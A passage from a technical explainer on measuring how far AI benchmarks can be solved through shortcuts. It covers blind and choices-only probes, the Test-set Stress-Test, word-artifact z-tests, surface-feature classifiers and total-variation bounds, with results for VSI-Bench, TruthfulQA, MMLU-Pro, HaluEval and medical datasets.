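The subtraction separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the other questions, even for a single question. In the example, the stop sign question has the highest bias score, 0.90, but no gain, because the model knew the colour of stop signs before training. A typical chair question has a lower bias score, 0.70, and a gain of 0.45. Both can be answered without the picture, but they need different fixes. The designer could fix the chair questions by balancing the counts, but a model would still know that stop signs are red after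 the other questions were rebalanced.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the model's probability for the correct option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. For a numerical question, the score is the mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit. In VSI-Bench, this is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer meets. If an object is 100 cm long and the model answers 88 cm, the error is 12%, so the answer meets eight of the ten tolerances and scores 0.8.

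The gain from training can differ depending on whether it is measured by the probability of the correct option or by accuracy. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points by probability but +5.4 by accuracy. This can happen if training makes a model less confident overall, so that the correct option ranks first slightly more often while its average probability falls.

How a designer assigns questions to folds also matters. Random assignment can put two questions about the same video in different folds, and a copy of the model trained on one may then use its answer to work out the other, for instance when both ask about the order in which objects appear. When Brown and colleagues repeated the VSI-Bench test with all the questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0, so shared scenes explain little of it. The researchers recommend that designers report both figures.

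### Results on five benchmarks

Brown and colleagues used the same settings for every benchmark, including five folds and one pass through the training questions for each copy. They calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns.

| Benchmark | What the questions are about | Zero-shot | TsT score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | Rooms shown in videos | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
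| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice only | | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical only | | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counts, positions and distances in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | Videos of many kinds | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple-choice only | Academic subjects | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | Images, chosen so that the image is necessary | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

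The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, are the ones built from templates. Brown and colleagues reported even larger gains, more than 30 points on each, in the first version of the work. Within VSI-Bench, the numerical questions gained most, plausibly because they ask for sizes, distances and counts, for which a typical value learned from other questions earns partial credit.

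Prompting a stronger model would not have been enough to reveal the shortcuts in CV-Bench. Random guessing scores 41.8%, since many questions have only two or three options. GPT-4o scored 44.8% without the images, which might have reassured a designer, but the much smaller trained probe reached 60.3. (The two scoring rules differ, so the comparison is approximate.) The results for VideoMME look more like those for MMMU. The probe learned little from the other questions, but GPT-4o answered 46.6% correctly without the videos, which suggests that it used knowledge from pretraining.

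Part of the gain from fine-tuning can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the original Qwen2-7B often began its reply with a word when the scoring required an option letter, while the fine-tuned copies had learned to reply with a letter. Brown and colleagues gave the original model's misformatted replies the credit of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the reported gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points. A designer who runs the same test should check how many zero-shot replies are in the wrong format before interpreting the gain.

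### The MMStar control

A probe that gained 15 points on every benchmark could not distinguish good benchmarks from bad ones. Brown and colleagues therefore ran the test on MMStar, where they expected only a small gain because its designers had discarded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand.

Zero-shot, the blind Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The procedure therefore does not produce a large gain on every benchmark, and it can reveal a difference between two benchmarks that zero-shot blind prompting misses.

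MMStar has 1,500 questions and VSI-Bench has 5,130, so some of the difference could come from the MMStar copies having far fewer examples to learn from. Training on the same number of questions from each would be a fairer comparison. The gain of 5.4 is also not zero, and Brown and colleagues describe a small gain only as a lower bound on what a stronger probe could learn.

### Fresh questions from the VSI-Bench templates

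Brown and colleagues also tested VSI-Bench with newly generated questions. They took rooms from the training parts of three collections of indoor scans, extracted the object counts, object positions and room sizes, and used these to fill in VSI-Bench's question templates. They then drew 10,000 of the resulting questions at random, with at most 20 of each type per room, to form VSI-Train-10k. The set covers seven question types and leaves out route planning, the only type that rules can't generate.

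Training on this set raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 18.8 points without the video and by 20.4 points with it, so the advantage from seeing the video grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points.

The templates and the ordinary regularities of indoor rooms seem to account for most of what a text-only model can learn here. Training on fresh questions raised the blind score of LLaVA-Video-7B, which uses Qwen2 as its language model, to 44.7. Cross-validation on the test set raised Qwen2-7B's to 42.7. If most of the patterns had been accidents of the test sample, fresh questions about other rooms should have helped much less. This evidence is indirect, because the two models trained on different numbers of questions and may have succeeded on different ones.

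To repair VSI-Bench, a designer would need to change the generator, for example so that it produces fewer rooms with exactly two of the object in question. Drawing a new test sample from the same generator would not fix the problem.

### Fine-tuning with the video and testing without it

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a stricter test of blind prompting in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. They first removed every question that a model could reliably answer blind. They started from Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips with labels such as "moving X left" or "covering X", and turned each clip into a multiple-choice question whose wrong options were other labels with the same objects filled in. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered each question three times without the video, with the options in a different order each time. They discarded every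 training and test question that it answered correctly all three times.

On the remaining test questions, the model scored 19.3% without the video, which is below chance. Fine-tuning it on the 57,000 remaining training questions, with the videos, raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video and from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. Part of the increase without the video is a statistical effect. The filter kept questions that this particular model got wrong, so almost any change to the model would bring its score back up towards chance. But 49.8% is far above chance, so the text of the questions must have contained usable information that the filter left in.

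Shin and colleagues did not identify the pattern. The filter may have contributed to it. If a model scores below chance, the options it rates most plausible are wrong unusually often, and training can teach it to avoid them.

The pattern was easy to learn. Text-only accuracy was far above chance after one pass through the data, and also with only 1,000 training questions. Seven models, with up to 32 billion parameters, each gained at least 20 points without the video. The result for 1,000 questions is encouraging for cross-validation, because many benchmarks are about that size.

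In this experiment, unlike in the Test-set Stress-Test, the model could see the videos during training. The experiment can therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning picks up the shortcut even when better evidence is available, which a blind probe cannot show. However, it probably underestimates cheatability, because a model that can rely on the video is less likely to learn every pattern in the text and may perform badly when the video is suddenly missing.

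*SurgCheck* (2026) used the same approach with questions about images of surgery. It fine-tuned LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B, a model that reads images and text, then removed the images at test time. The score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about the surgical action, and from 52.6 to 47.8 on questions about the target of the action. On two other question types, which require spatial reasoning or combining several facts, the model scored just 11.1 and 6.4 without the images. An average over the four types would have hidden this difference, so it helps to break a blind score down by question type before deciding what to rewrite.

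### Training on the answer options alone

Chandak and colleagues removed even more of the input by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone. They used a benchmark's training split if it had one and otherwise a random half of the test set. Splitting the test set in half is simpler than using five folds, but the model trains on fewer examples and only half the questions get a held-out score.

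| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Shortcut accuracy (%) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 14 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 31 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 33 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 10 | 51 | 41 |

MMMU-Pro is meant to test whether a model can combine an image with a question about it, but the probe got half the answers right without being given either the image or the question.

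Other researchers had shown that a model could do well on the original TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out among four options, so the benchmark's makers released TruthfulQA v2, with only one wrong option per question. This removed the odd-one-out shortcut, yet the probe still reached 83%. Some of that accuracy may come from factual knowledge rather than careless writing. Many TruthfulQA options are complete statements, such as that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, and a model can judge whether these are true without seeing the question. The shortcut accuracy includes these successes as well as those that depend on style.

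For a benchmark with two options, the result has a simple mathematical reading. Chandak and colleagues point out that the theoretical measure of how well right and wrong options can be told apart is the total variation distance. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Let $P$ be the distribution of option pairs in which the correct one comes first, and $Q$ the distribution of pairs in which it comes second. If both orders are equally common, no classifier can exceed this accuracy:

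$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)}{2}$$

An accuracy of 83% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.66, apart from sampling error. The inequality gives no upper limit on the distance, because a better classifier might score higher.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU has four options per question, mostly from human exams. To make MMLU-Pro, its designers had GPT-4 Turbo add wrong options, for up to ten per question. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but shortcut accuracy rose from 39% to 41%. YourBench uses a language model to write the questions and all the options from a document. On its imitation of MMLU, shortcut accuracy was 61%.

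SuperGPQA fits the same pattern. It was made by expanding GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with the help of language models. GPQA's designers took explicit measures against choices-only shortcuts, and according to shash42 they trained models on their own data to find and remove problematic questions. These comparisons are suggestive but not controlled, since the benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and the number of questions available for training. A more direct test would use two copies of the same questions, with wrong options written by people in one and by a language model in the other, and train the same probe on each copy.

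A probe can use the length of the answer options, as one of Chandak and colleagues' examples from MMLU-Pro shows. The question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six items, while each of the nine wrong options lists three. A writer who wants a correct answer to be complete tends to make it long, and someone who adds wrong options later may not match that length.

### Medical image questions

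Researchers have often applied this kind of test to medical benchmarks in 2026. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two text-only models, called "guessers", on six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. One guesser, with four billion parameters, saw only the answer options. The other, with nine billion, also saw the question text. The results are for 3,743 questions that neither had trained on.

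| Dataset | Chance (%) | Options only (%) | Question and options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | 20.0 | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 25.0 | 51.7 | 70.2 |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.0 | 34.5 | 56.1 |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 26.0 | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| AMBOSS image questions | 17.2 | 33.0 | 87.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.0 | 26.5 | 34.4 |
| All six | 22.1 | 38.1 | 53.8 |

The options-only guesser beat chance on all six datasets, but by very different margins. On MedThinkVQA, the correct option is the longest in 41.7% of the questions, so always choosing the longest would score about 42% at most. The guesser scored 57.8%, so it must have used cues besides length. On AMBOSS, the options contain much weaker clues and almost all of the blind success depends on the question text, so the designer should look at the written case descriptions, which apparently contain enough information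 to make most of the images unnecessary.

In MedThinkVQA, a guesser that saw the question and the options scored 54.7%, while one that saw only the options scored 57.8%. The two guessers differ in size and training data, which may explain the gap. But a model that sees both could ignore the question and score at least 57.8%, so 54.7% underestimates how well a model can cheat using the text. When a designer trains several probes, the tightest lower bound for a given set of inputs is the best score among the probes that saw those inputs or only some of them.

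Wang and colleagues also prompted thirteen configurations of open models on the same datasets, without training. Given only the options, the prompted models averaged 29.7%, compared with 38.1% for the trained guesser. Given the question as well, they averaged 54.0%, about the same as the guesser's 53.8%. The comparison is rough, because the prompted models answered all 7,706 questions and some of them are larger than the guessers, but the pattern resembles the contrast between VSI-Bench and MMMU. Success with only the options depends on habits of the question writers, which a model has to learn from examples, while a full case description lets a model use medical knowledge it already has.

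The options-only guesser was also given the name of the dataset and computed facts about each option, such as its rank by length and whether it contains a number. A stricter test would have withheld this information. Knowing the dataset lets a model use patterns specific to that dataset's question writers. Including the name is reasonable for an audit, since a developer who tunes a model for a benchmark knows which benchmark it is, but the result is not directly comparable with one from a probe given only the options.

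Most of its training data also came from outside the six datasets. It trained first on about 470,000 records, largely from other collections of medical questions, and then on about 15,500 from the target datasets. This approach is useful for small benchmarks because a probe can learn how multiple-choice questions are generally written from a large related collection, then adapt to the benchmark's few hundred questions.

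Mixing sources raises the risk that a test question ends up in the training data. Wang and colleagues wrote each training question in four prompt formats, so they split the questions into training and test sets before making the versions. Otherwise, one version of a question could have ended up in training and another in the test, and the guesser could have scored well from memory. They also excluded every training record whose identifier or text matched a test question. Exact matching misses paraphrases of the same case, a particular risk with medical exams because different collections often cover the same material.

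## Simple probes that show what the shortcut is

Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, but a designer can't learn from that score which clues the model used or what to rewrite. A simpler probe often scores lower, but a person can see how it reaches its answers, which may depend on a clue such as the length of an option or the word "no".

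Simple probes also give less ambiguous evidence than a large language model, which may answer correctly because it learned the facts in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only on single words and word pairs is too simple to develop the skills that benchmarks test. If the classifier reliably predicts an answer, a model can probably get that answer without those skills.

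| Probe | How it answers | What a designer can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | Applies one test, such as "choose the longest option" | The rule itself |
| Word-label test | Counts how often each word occurs with each label | A list of suspicious words |
| Logistic regression | Multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results | The size and sign of each weight |
| Decision tree | Follows a series of yes/no questions to an answer | The questions and their order |
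| Random forest | Averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data | How much each feature contributed overall |

### Testing one word at a time

Poliak and colleagues' word counts showed that "nobody" always went with contradiction in SNLI. But any word that occurs only once also goes with a single label every time, so a designer needs a way to tell a real pattern from luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard hypothesis test. Suppose a word occurs in $n$ examples, and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of them have a given label. If the word carried no information, that fraction should be close to $p_0$, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for three. The z-statistic measures the difference in standard errors:

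$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The two-option version of TruthfulQA provides an example. It has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found the word "no" in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones. So $n$ is 244, $\hat{p}$ is 195/244, or 0.799, and $p_0$ is 0.5:

$$z = \frac{0.799 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 244}} \approx 9.3$$

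"Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, which gives a z of 7.8. It is more one-sided than "no" but less common, so there is less evidence. "Never", with seven true answers and six false ones, has a z of only 0.3.

A designer who tests thousands of words will find some high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if at least about 57% of its examples have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

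The test flagged many more words than earlier analyses had. Those analyses ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on $\hat{p}$ when the labels are equally common, and used arbitrary cut-offs to exclude rare words. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the purpose clauses (such as "to catch a stick") that Gururangan and colleagues had noticed in neutral sentences. A high z is strong evidence of a link between a word and a label, but the link may be weak. A word that raises the chance of a label from 33% to 36% hardly helps a model unless the model can combine many such clues.

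Gardner and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why collecting more data doesn't remove artifacts. Imagine a writer who thinks of examples for a task with two labels. Whenever a certain word comes up with the label the writer doesn't associate with it, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and thinks of another. For every example of the word kept with the expected label, only $1-r$ survive with the other one, so the expected label's share is:

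$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, that share is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. By this formula, the figures for "no" in TruthfulQA correspond to an $r$ of about 0.75, as if the writers had discarded three out of four false answers containing the word.

The test treats every link between a single word and a label as an artifact. Gardner and colleagues defend this with the example of "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews. A competent reader would not rely on the word alone, because the review might be sarcastic or say the film was not amazing. They use the term "competency problem" for a task in which no single feature should give information about the label. Few people would object to this assumption for natural language inference, but it is more debatable for review sentiment,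 where word choice is a large part of how people express an opinion.

The word list often points to the cause. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) applied the test to the answer options of RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exam questions. The words most strongly linked to correct options were "and", "above", "may", "b" and "c". Options such as "all of the above" and "both B and C" would explain all of these except "may", and a designer could check that by searching the dataset for such options.

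Some designers have run the test on their own data. *CKBP v2* (2023), a common-sense knowledge dataset, reports 83 artifacts among 3,852 words, ignoring words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and judges them harmless because they are infrequent. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese inference dataset about time, took a more useful approach, running the test during data generation and changing the vocabulary and templates to break the links it found.

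The same kind of check works for data that is not ordinary language. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, diagrams of a system in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One question is whether the system can get stuck. A program builds most of the nets to have a chosen yes/no answer, which could leave clues to it. For example, the nets that get stuck might tend to be smaller. The designers balanced the yes/no answers and shuffled the names of the parts to hide the order of construction. They also report checking that simple surface statistics do not reliably separate the two answers.

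### Test-taking rules for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has had three rounds of this kind of scrutiny. Its makers originally intended it for free-form answers, and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of each other so that graders could recognise different wordings. In the multiple-choice format, which had one correct option and several wrong ones, the paraphrases became clues. In 2025 two researchers on a Google DeepMind project published an analysis of 256 of these questions, based on two rules that anyone can apply without seeing the question:

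1. **Eliminate any option that implies another option.** Only one option can be correct. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so if both are listed, the first must be wrong.
2. **Choose the odd one out.** If five options describe various misfortunes and the sixth says that nothing happens, choose the sixth.

Random guessing scores 22.4% on these questions, and always choosing the odd one out scores 73%. The researchers combined the two rules in a small decision tree, which checks how many options each rule leaves and guesses among the smaller group. They calculated that the tree would score 79.6% if it applied both rules perfectly, compared with 80.8% for the best published result at the time. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

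They later added a correction after a colleague found a logical flaw in the elimination rule. The flaw means that the rule's separate score of 49.2% is probably a slight overestimate, and the 79.6% may be one too, but they did not relabel the 256 questions to check. The 66.6% is more reliable because it comes from running the program and comparing its choices with the answer key. Even that figure may not be due to the rules alone, since Gemini's extensive knowledge of common myths could influence which option it picks as the odd one out.

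The TruthfulQA team responded with the two-option version. They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it similar to the correct answer in format and length where possible. They found that models scored about as well on the new version as on the old one, which suggested that the models had not relied much on the paraphrases, but they still recommended the new version.

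### Six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues then tested the two-option version with logistic regression. Their classifier sees one answer at a time, without the question, and only as six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

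They call this set of features SURFACE6. The classifier calculates the probability that an answer is true as

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_6 x_6)}}$$

where $x_1$ to $x_6$ are the features, rescaled to have the same spread, and the $\beta$ values are learned from the training folds. A positive weight means that the feature is more typical of true answers. In five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question always in the same fold, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing.

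To find out which features mattered, the researchers retrained the classifier with one feature left out at a time. Without the number of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Leaving out any other single feature lowered accuracy by less than one point. The opening negation is informative, since a quarter of the true answers have one, compared with 6% of the false ones, but leaving it out didn't lower accuracy at all because the number of negations already includes it. When the researchers removed both negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%. Designers who run this kind of test should therefore remove related features as a group as well as one by one.

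The redesign made true and false answers fairly similar in length, averaging 9.4 and 8.6 words, but they still differ in how often they use negation. This is partly because many of the questions ask about myths, and the truth is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often natural in such answers, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, style should not reveal so much about which answers are true. A designer who agrees could add questions whose true answer is a surprising "yes".

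Once researchers know the rule, they can also write questions on which it fails. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 questions in which the false answer was long and hedged and opened with a negation, while the true one was a short, positive statement. The six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, got all of them wrong. It scored 59.5% on another 131 questions written without regard to these features. Namjoo and colleagues also used the features to select a cleaned 476-question subset of TruthfulQA.

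### Answer length in HaluEval

In some datasets, a single feature such as length is enough for a shortcut. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). In its question-answering part, the correct answers average 2.3 words and the hallucinated ones 11.2. The two researchers who analysed TruthfulQA's original format found that labelling every answer in this part of HaluEval longer than 27 characters as a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. The table compares the best length rule for each part of HaluEval with GPT-3.5, an older language model that did the task as intended.

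| Part of HaluEval | Best length rule (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Dialogue | 82.6 | 72.4 |
| Summaries | 67.4 | 58.5 |

The researchers chose each cut-off to give the highest accuracy on the same data they used to test it. This slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, but a rule with one adjustable number can't overfit much.

Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw because it copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval's question-answering part. Namjoo and colleagues measured how well the six surface features separate the labels by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.973 on the original examples and 0.971 on the copied ones, compared with 0.715 on TruthfulQA. On MedHallu, a newer medical benchmark, it was 0.821 with all six features and 0.710 with word count alone,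 so matching the lengths of the answers would leave other clues in place.

### A random forest on VSI-Bench

Logistic regression adds up its features, so it can miss patterns that depend on a combination of them, such as a size that is typical for a bed but not for a kettle. A random forest can learn such patterns. One version of the Test-set Stress-Test replaces the language model with a random forest trained on features that Brown and colleagues designed for each type of question, such as the object mentioned and the average answer for that object in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

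The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for the frequency baseline. When all the questions about a room were in the same fold, its score fell to 38.8%, so almost half of its advantage came from training on other questions about the same room. Most of the drop was on questions about the order in which objects appear in the video.

On questions about the size of an object, the forest scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for the baseline. One feature, the average size of that kind of object (on a logarithmic scale), had an importance of 0.968 out of 1, where importance is a feature's share of the total improvement from all the splits in the trees. The forest was mostly predicting the typical size of each kind of object, which works when that size hardly varies. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so the average is usually close enough for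 full or nearly full credit. The average is a poor guess for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A designer can drop the questions about dishwashers or look for rooms with more unusual ones.

Hand-designed features can accidentally contain the answer. A forest may use how often "chair" was the correct answer in the training folds, but not how often the current question's correct answer was correct elsewhere, because looking that up requires knowing the answer. Brown and colleagues excluded several features for this reason, and suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and recalculating that fold's features. If any value changes, the feature depends on the answers it is supposed to help predict.

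### Having a language model propose the rules

All of these probes depend on someone thinking of the right features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a rule, a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never" in the hypothesis. A program then runs every rule on the data, tests whether the matching examples have an unusual mix of labels, and repeats the test on held-out examples. Because the rules are code, a designer can read them and run them again on a revised dataset.

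On 5,000 examples from MultiNLI, the method selected ten rules. They included the known clues of negation and sentence length, and three variants of word overlap, where a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words tends to be entailed. A hypothesis-only probe can't find overlap because it isn't given the premise. The method also works on longer texts. In one part of RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length and formatting, not particular words. In another part, none of the 95 candidate rules passed the tests. That part may have no surface clues, or it may have clues these rules can't express, such as topic or tone.

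Ravuru and Srivastava disagree with Gardner and colleagues about words like "amazing". They expect sentiment words to be linked to the label because they regard those words as part of what a sentiment task measures. To test whether a model depended on such words, they had a language model remove them from reviews while preserving the opinion. BERT's predictions barely changed for any of the 13 features they could test this way. This suggests BERT did not depend on those words, but whether a benchmark should allow them as clues still depends on what its designer wants to measure.

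### How simple and strong probes differ

A simple probe can find only what its features measure. SURFACE6, designed with TruthfulQA in mind, gets an AUC of 0.591 on SNLI, where a classifier that uses the words themselves labels 67% of the hypotheses correctly. The clues in SNLI are words such as "sleeping", which none of the six features record. A designer who ran only SURFACE6 would badly underestimate how easily shortcuts can solve the dataset.

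On the two-option TruthfulQA, the six-feature classifier scored 68.9% and the fine-tuned language model scored 83%. This gap is harder to interpret, since factual knowledge may account for part of it. The tasks also differ slightly, because the language model chose between two answers, while the six-feature classifier judged each answer separately.

Two probes with the same score may detect different flaws. On VSI-Bench, the random forest scored 43.0% and the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B scored 42.7%. Brown and colleagues then used each probe to select the questions that most needed removing, 200 with the language model and 1,000 with the forest. Only 68 questions were on both lists, though two random lists of those sizes would share even fewer, about 39. With 200 questions on each list, the overlap was about 19.

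The lists differ most on object sizes. The forest selected 31.2% of those questions and the language model 0.4%. One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues ranked the forest's questions by their held-out score, but ranked the language model's by how much training had raised the score. A language model that can already estimate the usual size of a dishwasher improves little from training on more examples.

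The choice of language model also affects which questions rank highest. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. Changing the number or depth of the trees in the forest made little difference, so the forest's list is easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more complete. A designer with time for both probes can start with the questions that both select, then read those that only the language model selects to look for clues that the hand-made features miss.

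## What the number means statistically

On VSI-Bench, the random forest and the fine-tuned language model both scored about 43%, but they flagged mostly different questions. A model that had learned what both learned could well score higher than either, so neither score is the cheatability of VSI-Bench. A designer who reports one of these scores should know whether it is likely to be too high or too low, and by how much.

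### Why any one probe gives a lower bound

Take a probe that sees one answer option without its question and has to say whether the option is right or wrong. Suppose that right and wrong options are equally common. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a right option has the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a wrong one does. A probe that always gives the same verdict on the same text amounts to a list $S$ of the texts it calls right. It succeeds on right options that are on the list and on wrong options that are not:

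$$\text{accuracy}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(S) - Q(S)\big)$$

The best list contains every text that is more common among right options than among wrong ones, because adding such a text increases $P(S) - Q(S)$ and adding any other text does not. The difference this list reaches is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_S \big(P(S) - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

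The best possible accuracy is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the same form as the limit given earlier for pairs of options. A real probe usually falls short of this because the model can't represent the best list or was trained on too few examples to find it. This is why Chandak and colleagues call their shortcut accuracies lower bounds. A probe with accuracy $a$ implies that $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is at least $2a - 1$.

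The two-option version of TruthfulQA illustrates the gap. Namjoo and colleagues found the word "no" in 195 of 790 true answers and 49 of 790 false ones. The distance for that word alone is (195 − 49)/790, or 0.185, so no rule based only on it can get more than 59.2% of these answers right. Their six-feature classifier got 68.9%, so the distance for those features is at least about 0.38. The fine-tuned language model, with a bound of 0.66, was given both options at once, but that can only help, since a model can ignore one of them. Using more detail from the same answers can raise the distance but never lower it.

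A drawback of total variation as a target is that the distance is 1 whenever no text in a finished benchmark appears as both a right option and a wrong one, because a lookup list then separates the two perfectly. The useful quantity is the distance between right and wrong options under the process that produced them, which a designer can't compute from a finite sample. Held-out accuracy is evidence about that process because a lookup list doesn't help with options that aren't on it.

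### Comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options

Chandak and colleagues' probe did about equally well on MMLU-Pro (41%, ten options) and MMLU (39%, four options), but guessing contributes much more to the MMLU score. The usual correction assumes that a probe solves a share $p$ of the questions and picks at random among the $K$ options on the rest:

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{K} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

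For MMLU-Pro this gives (0.41 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 34%. For MMLU it gives (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 19%.

| Benchmark | Options | Shortcut accuracy (%) | Estimated share solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83 | 66 |

MMMU-Pro looks worse than TruthfulQA v2 in points above chance (41 versus 33). The correction reverses their order because TruthfulQA v2 has two options, so its maximum is only 50 points above chance. With two options, the formula reduces to $2a - 1$, which is also the lower bound on the total variation distance.

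The solve-or-guess assumption is often false, because a probe may rule out some options without identifying the correct one. A probe that rules out five wrong options out of ten on every question and guesses among the rest scores 20%. The formula converts this score to 11% of questions solved, although the probe has solved none.

This matters for MMLU-Pro, which has machine-written extra options. If a probe could spot all six added options but did no better on the original four than on MMLU, it would score 39% on both benchmarks. The formula, however, would give 19% solved on MMLU and 32% on MMLU-Pro. Much of the apparent increase could therefore come from extra options that are easy to discard, without any new clue to which of the original four is right. A designer can check this by counting how often the probe chooses an added option.

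If the number of options varies, the benchmark's average chance level can replace $1/K$. The random forest from the Test-set Stress-Test scored 56.1% on CV-Bench, where chance is 41.8%, so the estimated share solved is about 25%. The formula does not work for numerical questions with partial credit, which have no natural chance level, so the frequency baseline is the better comparison for them.

### Usable information

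Accuracy measures only whether the right answer came first, and total variation assumes a probe of unlimited ability. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that uses the model's probabilities and depends on what the model can do. In the paper's example, intercepted encrypted messages carry as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else.

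They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of models that an observer can use. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to answer $y$ after seeing $x$, and let $\varnothing$ be an empty input. Then:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

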